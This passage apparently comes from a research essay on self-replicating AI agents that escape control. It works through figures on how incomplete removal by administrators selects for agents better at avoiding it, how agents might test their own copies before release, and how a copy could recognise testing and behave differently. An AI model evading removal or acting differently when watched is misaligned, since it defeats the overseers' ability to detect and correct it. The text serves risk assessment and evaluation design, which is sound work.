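Boudry and Friederich seem to be right about the present, since no documented lineage has run through several generations outside tests. But breeding protects only the traits that breeders check, so other functions can still decay. Incomplete control can also select for agents that are better at avoiding it. Suppose each escaped agent makes ten copies, and administrators remove 95% of them before they copy themselves again. Each agent then leaves half a successor on average, and the lineage dies out. If one agent has a trait that lowers the removal rate to 85%, and its copies inherit that trait, it leaves 1.5 successors on average and its lineage grows.

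*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" to measure how close a system is to uncontrolled evolution. The assessment would examine the whole system around a model, because a model that can't evolve on its own might evolve when software lets it copy itself and pass on changes.

### Testing copies before release

An agent could also select among its own copies by testing each one before letting it run. This would remove some faults before they cause the lineage to lose a computer or damage anything.

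If tests catch 80% of harmful faults at the earlier rate of 0.5 per generation, about 67% of copies pass, and 90% of those have no new faults, compared with 61% of untested copies. Testing doesn't increase the number of fault-free copies, so it helps the lineage survive only if the agent can replace copies that fail. If the agent keeps trying until a copy passes, it needs to leave only about 1.11 successors instead of 1.65. It has to make about one and a half copies for each one it releases, which is a minor burden if computers to run on are scarcer than copies.

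The faults that get through are a biased sample. If the same tests miss the same kinds of fault every time, the average agent gains one undetected fault every ten generations, unless those faults also hinder copying. The share of copies that pass would stay at 67%, so the test results would not show the decline. Changing the tests from time to time could reveal older faults, but by then the parent would have them too, so the remedy would be to restore an earlier version.

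Rare failures are especially hard to detect. Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", judging a system by its behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal. Suppose a fault causes a serious failure in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. If a thousand copies with this fault each do a hundred tasks a day, they will produce about ten serious failures a day.

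Tests can miss faults that appear only after a delay, such as a log that fills the disk after six weeks, and faults in functions they don't cover. Comparing a copy's answers with its parent's can cover many functions with little effort, but it can't detect a fault they share. A copy might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. Selection would favour such a copy if the tests would otherwise reject it.

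Tests of a few agents may not predict what many will do together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would conclude that the population can't grow, although a population of 500 of the same agents could. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment, measuring how their success changes, and repeating the measurements for every new generation of models.
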